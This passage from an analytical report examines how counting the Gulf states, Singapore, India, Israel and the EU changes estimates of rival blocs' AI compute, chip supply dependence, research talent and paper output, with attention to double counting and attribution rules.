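| Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | 0 | Netherlands |
| South Korea, Taiwan, Netherlands | 0 | Netherlands |

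Each state receives all the credit in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one-third. Losing Taiwan would still eliminate all output, not just a third of it.

Each share also depends on how many indispensable states the analyst lists. If the analyst adds Japan for its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, there are four such states and each gets a quarter. Taiwan's share falls even though its factories have not changed.

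That list is difficult to draw up. According to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026), companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95% of the equipment and materials the US chip industry buys, but only 68% is made in those regions. The industry spends about $27 billion a year on these purchases, so at least $7 billion of goods come from those companies' plants elsewhere. A list based on headquarters would leave out the states where these plants are.

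China may belong on the list as well. It refines nearly all the world's dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for chipmaking tools, and it has restricted exports of gallium and germanium. If the bloc could make no chips at all without one of these Chinese supplies, China would receive as much credit for the bloc's chips as Taiwan does. RIETI notes that the restrictions have not yet directly reduced chip output, so for now the bloc seems able to manage with stocks and other sources.

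A planner also needs to know how likely each loss is and how long a replacement would take. If, for illustration, the annual risk of loss were 5% for Taiwan and 1% each for the Netherlands and South Korea, the expected loss from Taiwan would be five times that from either of the others, although each country's Shapley value would still be one-third.

The Shapley value also does not show what a second supplier is worth. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic and recommends lining up second sources in advance, along with mineral reserves and selective investment in capacity. If American factories could replace all of Taiwan's fabrication and packaging, Taiwan and the United States would each receive one-twelfth of the credit, about 8%, and the Netherlands and South Korea would each receive five-twelfths. In the leave-one-out test, removing either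 Taiwan or the United States would have no effect, because the other could take over.

Neither result measures the value of the American factories, which would save the bloc's entire output if production in Taiwan stopped. To estimate that value, a planner has to compare the bloc's output during a stoppage with and without the American factories, then weight the difference by the probability of a stoppage.

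## What changes when the Gulf states and Singapore are counted?

Taiwan makes chips that run mostly in other countries, while the Gulf states host and finance compute that American companies designed and often own. Singapore does some of this too, and billions of dollars of chip sales also pass through it on paper. How much the Gulf states and Singapore add to a bloc's total depends on whether an analyst counts unbuilt data centres, and on which country gets credit for an American company's chips abroad.

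### What the Gulf states have built so far

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, and the partners planned to switch on its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

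*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished two buildings for those 200 MW. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman. The Emirati newspaper الاتحاد's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) describes the same news as the completion of major construction stages. Buildings can be finished before any chips are running in them, so the 200 MW belongs between "operating" and "under construction".

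Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than 6 GW, but its current projects are much smaller. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of additional Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips. It plans to start deploying them in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

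Humain's latest loans fund much more grid capacity than the chips they pay for would use. It signed two in November, worth up to $667 million together. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one pays for chips drawing about 25 MW, while the other pays for grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW. Counting the grid connections as compute would overstate the computing capacity the loans pay for by a factor of about 40.

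Qatar is further behind. Its state-backed AI company, Qai, and the investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture in December 2025, but the country has no known campus on the scale of Abu Dhabi's.

| State | Operating or just built | Under construction or on order | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Existing cloud data centres; buildings for 200 MW in Abu Dhabi | Rest of the 1 GW Stargate UAE; 100 MW in Ajman | 5 GW in total |
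| Saudi Arabia | Existing cloud data centres | 100 MW on the Red Sea; up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems | More than 6 GW |
| Qatar | Small sites | No large site known | $20 billion joint venture |

Companies publish little about the chips they already run in the region. Microsoft, an exception, said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and licences to bring in 60,400 more. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's rated speed, so the installed and licensed chips together equal about 26,000 H100s.

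### Who can buy American chips

Since July 2026 the UAE government and approved companies have been able to buy advanced AI chips without a US licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and its subsidiary Core42, along with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, and the government's exemption does not cover state-owned corporations.

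The approval of the two Emirati companies comes with an unusual condition. They must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

The rule moved the UAE into an export group of mostly NATO members and other allies. Freifeld reports that the UAE is the group's only member outside all the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are not in the group, so buyers there still need licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

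### What the war in Iran changed

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts US troops.

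The UAE is revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four people told Reuters that it will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, also reports that construction continued after the companies took steps to protect their workers.

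The war has therefore left the first gigawatt largely intact and made the other four less certain. Each new site would need its own grid connection. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full project's consumption at up to a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the global expansion of compute.

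### How a ranking gave the UAE more compute than the world has

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the UAE second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts the whole world at 17.1 million. The ten countries in the TRG ranking add up to about 79 million, more than four times that world total.

Most of the error almost certainly comes from counting planned clusters. TRG used Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes planned ones, and credited the UAE with 6.4 GW of power capacity. The Abu Dhabi campus would account for 5 GW of that, although its first two buildings were not finished until a year later. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world's AI data centres together had about 30 GW at the start of 2026. At 6.4 GW, the UAE alone would have had more than a fifth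 of that.

South Korea's entry has the same problem. TRG lists South Korea at 3 GW, which is the size of a single project on Europe 2031's list of announcements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in the country.

But planned power explains only part of the 23.1 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW. Each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a gigawatt supports roughly 1.25 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 6.4 GW would support 8 million. The rest probably comes from assumptions about more efficient future chips, or from a mistake in the data.

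TRG Datacenters' own data are inconsistent. It also reports about 188,000 AI chips in the UAE, and that count and its total for the country's computing power can both be right only if the average chip is as fast as 123 H100s.

The error matters for comparisons between blocs. In the ranking, the United States has 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the other nine countries together have 39.6 million, a difference small enough to be due to rounding. The United States also has about 99 times as much compute as China in the ranking, so the ranking is wrong about both the size of the American lead and how secure it is.

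### The bloc's compute with and without the Gulf

TRG lists 188,000 chips in the UAE and 54,000 in Saudi Arabia, and these counts are more plausible than its compute totals. If every chip were running and as fast as a GB200, the two countries would have about 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is a rough upper limit. The true figure is probably much lower, since some of the chips may only be planned and many are older.

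The table applies Epoch AI's shares of located compute to the AI Index's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which gives the United States about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million. The last two columns show the ratio of compute on the American side to compute on China's side. The table leaves out other partners to show the Gulf's effect.

| Gulf compute counted | Amount | Gulf with the US | Gulf with China |
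|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Existing chips, upper limit | 0.6 million | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Existing chips and the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi | 0.85 million | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Existing chips and all 11 GW announced | 14.4 million | 15.6 | 0.8 |

Counting operating capacity barely changes the result. Even if the new buildings were full of chips, including the Gulf would raise the American ratio only from 7.2 to 7.7. World compute has also grown since the AI Index made its estimate.

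Counting the Gulf's announced capacity doubles the American lead if the Gulf sides with the United States and reverses it if the Gulf sides with China. Neither comparison is valid, because the last row adds data centres that may open around 2030 to the chips other countries have today. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2031, with a little under 70% in the United States and about 15% in China. The Gulf's 11 GW would then be 3% of the total. The United States would have about 4.6 times China's capacity if the Gulf were left out, 4.8 times if the Gulf were on the American side, and 3.8 times if it were on China's.

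That comparison is in gigawatts, which overstates China's relative computing power because its chips are less efficient. It also depends on the Gulf states finishing everything they have announced. They would need American chips to do so, and Washington could stop supplying them long before they had 11 GW to bring to China's side.

### Whose compute is the Abu Dhabi campus?

At Abilene's rate, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Counting by location gives all of them to the UAE. Counting by ownership or use could give them to either country:

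| How the analyst counts | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 250,000 | 0 |
| Ownership, if a US partner owns the chips | 0 | 250,000 |
| Ownership, if G42 owns the chips | 250,000 | 0 |
| Ownership, if G42 owns them and becomes a US company | 0 | 250,000 |
| Use, if OpenAI runs its models on them | 0 | 250,000 |
| Use, if G42 runs its own services on them | 250,000 | 0 |

The export rule could therefore change which country a whole data centre counts towards, even if the chips stay where they are. If G42 owns the hardware and becomes an American company by April 2027, an analyst counting by ownership would have to reclassify all of it as American.

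Use will probably be mixed. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. If OpenAI runs those models, the compute is American by use even though the customers are Emirati. G42 also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and the compute it runs for that business would be Emirati by use.

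Saudi projects are mixed as well. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the 84 MW Humain announced in October is for an unnamed American customer. About 60% of that compute would count as American if compute were classified by who uses it. DataVolt also aims to export compute from its $1 billion data centre at NEOM, the Saudi development on the Red Sea, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026).

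Epoch AI attributes 71% of world compute to five American owners. That share includes any chips they have in the Gulf, so adding the compute located there would count those chips twice.

Gulf money poses a similar problem because it can be counted twice. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres built under Stargate, the venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Any chips this money buys for a site in Texas are already in the American total, so an analyst who lists Gulf capital as a separate contribution counts the same investment once as money and once as compute.

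### The case for counting the Gulf

The Trump administration treats the UAE as a partner. In the new export rule, the Commerce Department cites Emirati help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls, which an American officer based there helps monitor. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues provide the best evidence for the economic argument. They model the lifetime value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries, accounting for construction, equipment, electricity, taxes, revenue and delays. The value is highest in the UAE, 3.5% above the United States, and lowest in Germany.

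Speed is the main reason. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost.

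The UAE could easily lose its small lead, however, and the main estimate leaves out the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled a short war that delays the project by six months and raises building and insurance costs. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. In a prolonged war, with a one-year delay and higher costs, it falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth place. Even without a war, the United States would overtake the UAE by speeding up its own projects by nine months.

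The UAE can therefore be ranked beside the United States, but not clearly ahead of it. The model also estimates what one more data centre would earn, not how many the country could support. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the Gulf's power supply could support the volume the world will need.

### The case against

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states without depending on them. They object to those governments' close ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance, and they warn that valuable data centres in a volatile region would become military targets. They also want democracies to host most of the world's AI, and the Gulf monarchies do not count as democracies on any of the three main democracy indices.

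Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposes the export rule, citing reported concerns that technology could be diverted to China. She also says that the royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, President Trump's crypto company. Officials had argued over earlier licences for G42 partly because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate inside the administration.

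If Gulf companies served Chinese customers, some of the region's compute would count as Chinese if classified by user, even though it is located in a partner state. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China reduces that risk, but licence-free sales remove one point at which US officials could check.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Gulf belongs in a count of places where American companies can expand quickly. A count of compute that democracies control should include only the Gulf chips that companies from democracies own or use, and should treat even those as exposed to the host government and Iranian missiles.

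### Why Singapore's chip sales overstate its chips

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributes 18% of the company's revenue ($23.7 billion) to Singapore and 13% to China. An analyst who assumed these figures showed where the chips were would conclude that Singapore had more of Nvidia's hardware than China.

However, the figures show where Nvidia sent its bills. According to the report, customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, and Nvidia almost always ships the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, or at most about $2.6 billion, so the billing figure is at least nine times the value of the products shipped there. In the quarter ending in July 2025, Singapore's share of billed revenue rose to 22%, but Nvidia said that more than 99% of the data centre compute revenue billed there was for US-based customers.

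A billing address does not show where a chip is, who owns it or who uses it. If an American cloud company pays through a Singapore office for chips that it installs in Ohio, those chips count as American by location, owner and user. Adding Singapore's billed sales to the US total would count them twice. Even figures for chips shipped to Singapore may overstate how many stay there, because some are sent on to other countries, including Malaysia.

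Under current US policy, most companies in Singapore can buy advanced chips without a licence, but subsidiaries of Chinese companies cannot. The Commerce Department's rule in the Federal Register applies the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate.

After the correction, Singapore still has substantial data centre capacity. Its government counted more than 1.4 GW in 2024 and planned to add at least 300 MW. The existing capacity is seven times that of the first stage in Abu Dhabi. But it covers every kind of computing, and much of it runs ordinary cloud services, so it cannot be converted into H100-equivalents at Abilene's rate.

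Singapore also contributes research and money. A national programme, AI Singapore, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. A version released in late 2025 is built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so counting Singapore's research with the American side hides a Chinese input. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, was a lead investor in the American company Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part. Any compute Anthropic pays for with that money is American by use, whether or not an analyst counts Singapore or the UAE in the bloc.

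## What changes when India and Israel are counted?

India and Israel host little AI compute today. They mainly contribute people and companies, which are harder to assign to a state than chips in a data centre. For example, a researcher may be born in one country, study in a second and work in a third.

### Birth, study or work

A hypothetical researcher who was born in Chennai, took both her degrees in California and now works at an AI laboratory in London is Indian by birth, American by study and British by work. If Google owns the laboratory, an analyst who classifies researchers by their employer's headquarters will count her as American. A bloc of the United States and the United Kingdom therefore includes her by study and by work, but not by birth.

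Her last move is not unusual. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) reached the finding in its title by tracing graduates of American universities through the addresses on their papers.

Talent studies often have no record of where people were born, so they use the country of the first degree. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this "a rough proxy for country of origin". It correctly classifies someone from India who takes a first degree there and then leaves for graduate school, but it counts someone from India who takes a first degree in the United States as American by origin.

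Most counts of research output are based on where the authors work. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, links authors to the country of the institution where they worked when the article came out.

The rule for assigning researchers to countries can matter more than any swing state. The Economist analysed a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. Half the researchers who wrote them had begun their studies in China and 12% in the United States. By workplace, China had about 37% of top researchers and the United States 32%. Because China has half the researchers by first degree, no list of partners would put the American side clearly ahead on that measure. Neither country has half by workplace, so the lead depends on which partners are counted.

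### Counting India's emigrants twice

The think-tank MacroPolo built the best-known tracker of AI talent from papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. It found that 12% of the most elite researchers had taken their first degree in India, a larger share than for any other country except the United States, but almost none of them worked in India, as the Indian news site ThePrint reported. Among the wider group of top researchers, 53% worked outside the country of their first degree, and over half of those were from China or India (MacroPolo, 2020). India's share as a country of origin was lower in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

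Suppose an analyst assigns the 2019 elite to countries by workplace, then adds India and credits it with 12% based on where people studied. The world's shares now add up to about 112%, because the analyst has already counted nearly all of India's 12% in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. If the bloc includes those countries, adding India raises its total but adds almost no researchers.

The same mistake is possible with other datasets. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) covers 157,470 researchers, in all fields, who have worked at an Indian institution at any point in their careers. That group suits a study of careers, but it includes people who have left, so its size overstates how many researchers India has now.

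Counting researchers by workplace in every country removes most of the double counting. Some remains in figures for papers, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits a paper once to each country where an author works. If Meera, who works in Britain, writes a paper with a colleague in Bengaluru, Britain and India are each credited with one paper, and a bloc containing both is credited with two.

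Most of the people whom an analyst might count twice left years ago, and few leave now compared with the number who stay. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 India had the largest net outflow of AI authors and inventors among the countries it covers, at 16.9 on a 12-month rolling average. If that means people per month, India lost about 200 over the year, or 0.4% of the 50,460 it had. Moves to the United States from all countries have also fallen by 89% since 2017. ThePrint infers in *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) that Indian researchers are beginning to stay at home.

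### Large in headcounts, small at the frontier

Data from the talent firm Zeki, which exclude China, show India with 50,460 AI authors and inventors. That puts it second to the United States, which has 220,520, and just ahead of Germany. But only 18.5% of the Indian group have a doctorate, compared with 42% of the American group. If only people with doctorates are counted, India has about 9,300 and drops to fifth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada.

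Broader measures of the workforce also favour India. AI skills appear on Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average, but analysts cannot add this rate to a bloc's total. India has 5.2% of the open-source AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, according to Open Source For You's *India’s Open Source AI Boom Outpaces Patents, Says Stanford*. Its share of AI patents granted in 2024 was 0.4%.

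The table shows how much India and Israel change the share held by Rhodium's G7+, which includes Israel but not India. The percentages come from adding up the figures for the countries that Stanford HAI and The Economist list, so they leave out some of the bloc's smaller members.

| Measure, 2025 | G7+ | G7+ with India | G7+ without Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors (21 countries) | 83.8% | 93.5% | 82.8% | Not covered |
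| Newly funded AI companies | 76.3% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 4.6% |
| Private AI investment | 91.5% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 3.6% |
| Lead authors at NeurIPS | 55.8% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 37.3% |
| Notable AI models | 65% | 65% | 65% | 34% |

Counting India adds almost ten percentage points in the first row and nothing in the last. In the NeurIPS figures, papers are counted under the country where the first author works, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which reprints the ranking. India had 28 first authors, the same number as the UAE, while China had 2,152 and the United States 1,810.

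The United States alone trails China by 342 lead authors, and adding India and Israel would close only 104 of that gap. The eight states on all four complete lists of American partners have 2,691 lead authors, enough to lead China without any swing state. The ranking has no separate entry for Taiwan. The Economist warns that NeurIPS counts may overstate China's strength, because Chinese academics have strong career reasons to publish there and leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies.

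India had only 1.4% of the papers at ten top conferences from 2018 to 2023, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*. It contributed to four of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, but Stanford HAI may also credit some of these to the United States or another partner.

Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025 includes countries with just one model, but neither India nor Israel appears in it. The chart shows 50 models for the United States and 30 for China. Goujon and colleagues report 45 and 31, using a version of the same database from a month earlier. The Indian developers Sarvam and BharatGen launched foundation models in February 2026, as Mint reported, too late for the 2025 count.

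The exception is the count of all AI papers, regardless of quality. India published 7.6% of the world's total in 2024, slightly more than the United States at 7.3%. China published 17.8%. The United States and Europe together published 18.3%, barely more than China, and adding India would raise their share to 25.9%. But Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of papers, a far larger share than India's, so the lead over China is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

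### What India has announced and what it has built

Goujon and colleagues put the AI data centres announced in India since 2025 at nearly 20 GW, if companies build all of them. India's working data centres, including those not used for AI, have about a tenth of that capacity. S&P Global counted 1.4 GW in mid-2025, with another 1.4 GW under construction. W.Media's *India’s DC capacity almost touched 1.5 GW in 2025* (2026) reports the Indian IT ministry's figure of almost 1.5 GW for 2025, up from 375 MW in 2020. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives the latest figure, about 1.9 GW for the financial year ending in March 2026.

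KPMG expects projects in development to add about 4.5 GW over five years. That would bring India to 6.4 GW in the early 2030s, a third of what companies have announced.

Even announced capacity is hard to add up. CRN Asia's *India’s AI data centre boom is real* counts about 30 large projects between March 2025 and April 2026, totalling 3.5 GW. Rhodium's total is 20 GW, probably because one count uses the final size of some campuses and the other uses the size of their first stages.

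*India's data centre capacity quadruples* (Energetica India) puts India's installed capacity at 1.7 GW. It also cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that Indian data centres used 11 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 1.3 GW. BloombergNEF expects them to use 91 TWh in 2035, an average of about 10 GW. Data centres rarely draw their full rated power, so that forecast allows for considerably more than 10 GW of capacity, but it is a decade away.

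India's AI capacity is smaller still. The government's shared computing programme has 38,231 graphics processors. If they are as fast as an H100 on average, they provide 0.2% of the world's AI compute and less than a sixth of what the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could hold. Private companies in India also have chips, so this is not a national total.

Ownership affects the count in India, as it does in the Gulf. The Indian groups Adani and Reliance have committed $210 billion, 45% of the investment announced, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced $84 billion. If sites are counted by owner, those of the three American companies count towards the United States whether or not India is in the bloc.

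### Is India needed for scale?

The argument for including India is mostly about its future size. *India Joins Pax Silica*, an article in the Indian foreign affairs magazine India's World, says that India has one of the world's largest pools of chip design engineers and a growing electronics market that can justify expensive investments. It argues that other Pax Silica members cannot match that scale in the same way. India also produces more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

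India's data and customers strengthen the case. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has about 1% of its data centre capacity, according to *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) by the Takshashila Institution, a think-tank in Bengaluru. India is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lang and colleagues, and over 100 million people there use ChatGPT each week.

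India's World also gives the main argument against treating India as a member of a bloc. India has traditionally kept up relations with several powers and avoided rigid alignment. The magazine says Pax Silica could impose export controls or conditions on sharing technology that limit India's dealings with countries outside the group. It also says India could be left with the lower-value work of packaging and assembling chips, and exchange old dependencies for new ones.

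Others in India want a separate agenda. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* summarises a series of events that the Indian think-tank ORF held before the summit in New Delhi. Participants wanted the Global South to shape AI to its own circumstances rather than merely adopt technology from elsewhere. The German broadcaster DW likewise saw the summit as a sign that India wants a say in who sets the terms for building AI.

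These arguments are compatible. India can be too large to ignore and still refuse to let Washington direct its AI resources. Rhodium gives India a political alignment score of exactly zero, which is consistent with this. Yet India has accepted some shared commitments by signing the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026 and the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology in November. Both are weaker than an export control law, but they count against the claim that India will stay out of American-led groups.

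American companies already benefit from much of India's scale, whether or not India takes sides. They sell to Indian users, employ engineers in Indian offices and recruit Indian graduates abroad. Membership in the bloc could add the Indian government's cooperation, for example on export controls or joint purchasing, but India's strategic autonomy makes that the least certain benefit. An analyst who includes India because of its market should therefore say what the bloc gains that American companies do not already have.

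### Why Israel ranks high but adds little

Israel attracted $3.58 billion of private AI investment in 2025, less than India's $4.09 billion. That year, 64 Israeli AI companies received funding for the first time, compared with 108 in India. But from 2013 to 2025, Israeli companies raised $18.5 billion, more than the $15.4 billion raised by Indian companies, according to Stanford HAI.

The Israeli business site CTech reports nearly 3,000 AI companies and about $11.8 billion of investment in 2025, more than three times Stanford HAI's figure. Part of the difference is probably that CTech defines an AI company more broadly. By its figures, AI took 89% of all investment in Israeli high-tech in 2025, up from 58% a year earlier, and some of that jump may come from companies that started to describe their existing products as AI. Even using CTech's figure for Israel and leaving every other country's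 unchanged, Israel would have less than 4% of the G7+ total.

Israel does better on per-person measures of AI strength because it has about 10 million people, compared with 340 million in the United States and 1.46 billion in India.

| 2025 figures | Israel | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS lead authors per million people | 7.6 | 5.3 | 0.02 |
| Newly funded AI companies per million people | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.07 |
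| AI authors and inventors per million people | 520 | 648 | 35 |
| Private AI investment per person | $359 | $841 | $3 |

Israel is ahead of the United States in the first two rows and behind in the others. It ranks eleventh in authors and inventors per person, well below Switzerland and Singapore.

A country with few people adds little to a bloc's total, even if its rate per person is high. Israel has about three times as many NeurIPS lead authors per person as the G7+ average, but only about 0.8% of the bloc's people, so it supplies about 2.4% of the bloc's lead authors. To supply 10%, it would need almost 13 times the average rate.

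Per-person figures are useful for judging how well a country trains researchers or supports new companies, but of little use for estimating how many experiments a bloc can run or how many engineers it can hire.

### Israeli work for American companies

Israel contributes more than these totals show because foreign companies do a good deal of their research there. Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 and still develops much of its data centre networking in Israel. Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and uses it to design AI chips. Google, Microsoft, Intel, Apple and Meta also have research centres there.

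Suppose an engineer in Tel Aviv works for an American company, publishes a paper as first author and helps build an AI model. Different datasets assign the work differently:

| What the analyst counts | Country credited |
|---|---|
| The paper, by the first author's place of work | Israel |
| The model, by the location of the main organisation | United States |
| The model, by every country with an affiliated institution | United States, and Israel if the database lists the local centre separately |
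| The company's chips, by its headquarters | United States |

The Economist uses the first rule, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the second, and Stanford HAI uses the third for notable models. Lang and colleagues use more than one rule in the same index, counting AI specialists by where their jobs are and notable models by the country of the organisation that developed them. The engineer would therefore add to Israel's talent score and to the American intellectual property score.

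If a bloc includes both countries, the choice of rule does not change its total, unless the third rule counts the model twice. The rule matters when an analyst removes Israel to see how much the bloc depends on it. The count of researchers then excludes the engineer, but the American total still includes the model and the chips, as if the company could have produced them without its Israeli staff. The same happens with American companies' engineers in Bengaluru when an analyst removes India. Removing either country therefore understates what the bloc would lose if the companies' offices there closed. To estimate that loss, an analyst would need to know how many of each company's staff work there, and how quickly the company could move them or hire replacements elsewhere.

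## What changes when the European Union is counted?

Like India, the EU has many AI researchers and few AI chips, so counting its 27 members can decide which side leads in some comparisons of research output but barely affects comparisons of compute. The EU also has ASML, which India has no equivalent of. Every new leading-edge chip factory needs ASML's machines, and no other bloc can replace them.

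### AI papers with and without the EU

In July 2025 Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, compared China's AI papers with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. He used data from the company's Dimensions database for 2000 to 2024. According to the company's announcement, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), China "matched" the other three together in 2024. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) uses "matched" in its text but "more" in its headline.

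Hook's figures support the headline. For 2024 they show 23,695 papers from China, 10,055 from the EU, 6,378 from the United States and 2,747 from the United Kingdom. China had 4,515 more papers than the other three combined, a lead of 24% over their total of 19,180. Without the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have 9,125 papers together, and China has 2.6 times as many.

Counting the EU therefore doesn't change who leads in this comparison, but it determines whether adding other partners could. Hook's world total is a little over 57,000, which leaves roughly 14,000 papers for all other countries, if the totals don't overlap. To overtake China, the American side with the EU needs about a third of those papers, which Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Australia might supply. Without the EU, it needs about 14,600, practically every remaining paper in the world, including Russia's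 and Iran's.

The EU features more prominently in two broader counts. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, more than four times Hook's total, and groups European countries by region. The European Commission's *Science, research and innovation performance of the EU 2024* (2024) covers all sciences, not just AI.

| Measure | China | American side without the EU | American side with the EU |
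|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 (Hook) | 23,695 | 9,125 | 19,180 |
| AI papers, 2024 (Stanford HAI, all of Europe) | 17.8% | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| Papers in all sciences, 2022 (European Commission) | 27.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% |

Whether the EU is counted clearly determines who leads in the last row. But that row is a poor guide to AI, because China has 42% of Hook's AI papers and only 27% of papers in all sciences. Counting the EU also changes who leads in the middle row, but only by half a percentage point, which is far less than the share of papers that Stanford HAI could not assign to a country.

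China leads again in the broadest count. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports on a white paper by Fudan University, a Shanghai research institute and a unit of the publisher Springer Nature. The white paper credits China with 273,900 AI publications in 2024, almost five times Hook's total for the whole world. The world total was 954,500, according to China Daily (2025), and China passed the EU and the United States combined in 2022. The white paper probably includes far more research that merely uses AI than Hook's count does.

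These sources' estimates of the size of the field differ by a factor of 17, but they show the same trend. Hung (2025) found that the combined American and EU share of AI papers fell from over 57% in 2000 to under 25% in 2025.

### How to count a joint paper

If a researcher in Paris and another in Munich write a paper together, it counts once for the EU as a unit but twice if an analyst adds the French and German totals. This happens under whole counting, which gives full credit to every country where an author works. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) both use this method.

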